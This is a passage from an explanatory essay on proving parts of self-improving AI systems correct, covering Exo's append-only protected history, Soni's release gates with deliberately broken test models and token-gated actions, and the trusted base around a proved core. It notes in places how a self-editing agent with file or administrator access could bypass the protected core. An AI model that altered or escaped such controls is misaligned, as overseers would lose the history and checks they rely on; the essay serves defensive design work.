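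A company could also strengthen the link, with less work, by running the model alongside the production code on every live request and denying access if the two disagreed. The model is fast enough for this, typically taking 6 microseconds to answer a request, compared with 10 for the production code. This runtime check would have caught the faulty `in` operation the first time it gave a wrong answer. It would not catch errors in the parser, because both versions would receive the same misread rule.

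### Exo's protected history

Cedar's model changes only when its developers change it. A system that edits itself needs a part it can't change, and *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent built around such a part. The agent can rewrite its own instructions, tools and memory management during a task, including the code that decides when to make further changes. A fixed core underneath stores the agent's history and controls which version of the editable code is active.

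The history contains every message, tool call and replacement of code. The core lets the agent add to it but not alter or delete anything. If Hₜ is the history after t steps, the rule is

Hₜ ≼ Hₜ₊₁

where ≼ means that the first history is the beginning of the second. A proof that the rule always holds takes only a few lines and works like a loop invariant. The history is intact at the start. Every operation that affects it goes through the core, and no operation that the core permits removes anything. The history is therefore still intact after any number of operations, however badly the agent edits its own code.

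This argument avoids the Löbian obstacle because the core does not rely on a new version's reasoning. The rule holds whatever that version does, so the proof still applies if the new version is more capable than the last or completely broken.

A component called the guardian decides whether to activate a new version. By the same reasoning, if the first version has some property and the guardian accepts only versions that have it, every version has that property when the core installs it. By default, however, the guardian checks only that the new code builds. The faulty ledger builds, so this guardian would let the core install it. Engineers could still use the protected history afterwards to find out which transfers had created money.

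In experiments, the ability to edit itself usually made the agent cheaper to run. On new tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the agent passed 96.9% with or without self-editing, but self-editing cut the average cost per task from $0.359 to $0.141. While training a character to fight in an online game, the agent edited itself 16 times and spent $3.71, compared with $7.26 and $7.95 for two other agents. It cost more than both when the goal was to complete as many different quests as possible, because there was little repetition to exploit.

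These results show that useful changes are still possible when the core is fixed. The experiments measured cost and success but did not test attempts to break the protection, so they are not evidence that the core is secure. The proof is also about an abstract description of the core. The actual core has about 20,000 lines of code, and a mistake in any line that handles the history could make the proof's assumptions false.

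The most important assumption, which Krentsel and colleagues state explicitly, is that the agent must not be able to edit the core. An agent with direct access to the stored files, or with an administrator's right to delete them, could bypass the core. Their development configuration gives broad write access and doesn't enforce this restriction, so the design's guarantee wouldn't hold if someone used that configuration in production.

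The guarantee also says nothing about progress. If a new version hangs, something outside it has to stop it and start an earlier one.

### Release gates and broken models

Preserving history is one fixed requirement. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes a way to enforce several such requirements as a system grows. Before developers add a capability, they write automated tests that it must pass. Each release must also pass all earlier tests and preserve a short list of invariants.

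The central invariant in Soni's own system, Antahkarana, concerns actions in the outside world. A control program examines each proposed action and, if it approves, issues a token valid only for that action. The parts that send messages or change files do not act without a token. To check the design, Soni wrote a simplified model with 291 reachable states, and a program examined them all. No state allowed an action without a token, an action by a process that a supervisor had already stopped, or reuse of a token.

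A checker that reports no violations may be unable to find any. IronFleet's build tool, for example, reported success after its prover had crashed. Soni therefore requires each checker to reject deliberately broken models. The checker rejected the model that bypassed the control program in four steps, the one that ignored the supervisor in eight, and the one that reused a token in five. If a later edit made the checker accept any of them, the release would fail.

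The faulty transfer function would make a good broken model for the ledger. Any checker for the sum rule would have to reject it before each release. But rejecting a broken model shows only that the checker can detect that kind of fault. If the only broken ledger added 1 to every payment, a checker that never tested a self-transfer would reject it and still approve the version that lets Ann create money.

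The system may propose changes to its own policy, such as the risk level at which it notifies a person, but it has no way to express a change to the program that judges proposals. A tested change that makes the policy stricter can take effect automatically, while one that loosens it needs a person's approval. This prevents a gradual loss of caution, but it may also make the system gradually less useful, because the strictest policy blocks everything.

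Soni followed the system through six further releases, as the number of tests grew from 122 to 563. The original invariants stayed the same and passed their checks each time. In a trial on real hardware, a small model improved from 20% to 70% accuracy by adopting a change it had proposed. The acceptance rule rejected one proposal that made the model more confident but not more accurate, and another that made it worse.

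Soni acknowledges that all of this evidence comes from the system's own developer, and that the exhaustive checks cover small models and leave out the learned components. According to the summary, the 291-state check covered six invariants, but the detailed account lists only three. Passing the same checks at every release is evidence that past changes didn't break the invariants, but it doesn't prove that future changes can't.

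To keep the model close to the real program, Soni replays recorded runs through it and fails the release if they don't fit the model. One million artificial but legal runs passed, and a run that bypassed the control program failed, as it should. This method is much like Cedar's comparison between model and code, and it has the same weakness with rare cases.

### Which part to prove

The best candidates for proof are parts whose failure would cause a large loss that people can't undo, such as a bank's limit on outgoing payments. Runtime checks are usually enough for parts without that risk, such as the layout of the bank's account page.

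The parts that let people recover from other mistakes are also worth proving correct. A bad rewrite may set the system back an hour if the code that restores old versions works, but it may erase everything the system had learned if it can also destroy those versions. The acceptance rule is worth proving too, since every later change depends on it.

Proving part of a system is more practical when that part is small and rarely changes. Exo's core is not fully proved, and it has 20,000 lines, about 20 times as many as the editable code the agent starts with. At the rate people proved seL4, proving the core would take about 46 person-years. AI would greatly reduce this work, but engineers could also start with the code that writes to the history and the code that activates new versions. A proof of those two pieces would remain useful through every edit the agent made to itself.

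Finally, someone has to be able to state what the part should do. Cedar's developers had a clear theorem for their decision engine, but they weren't sure what they could usefully prove about a model of the parser, so they tested the parser instead. For the same reason, proving that an AI agent stays within a spending limit may be more practical than proving that it spends money wisely.

The boundary around the proved part needs as much care as the part itself. A proof about the core doesn't protect a system that can replace the core with another program. The operating system's permissions, the administrator's passwords and the update process therefore belong to the trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the proof to hold. Unproved code in the trusted base has caused most of the known faults in verified systems. Engineers can keep the core on a separate machine that the AI system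 has no permission to change. That machine can also regularly compare the running core with the version they proved, and stop the system if the two differ.
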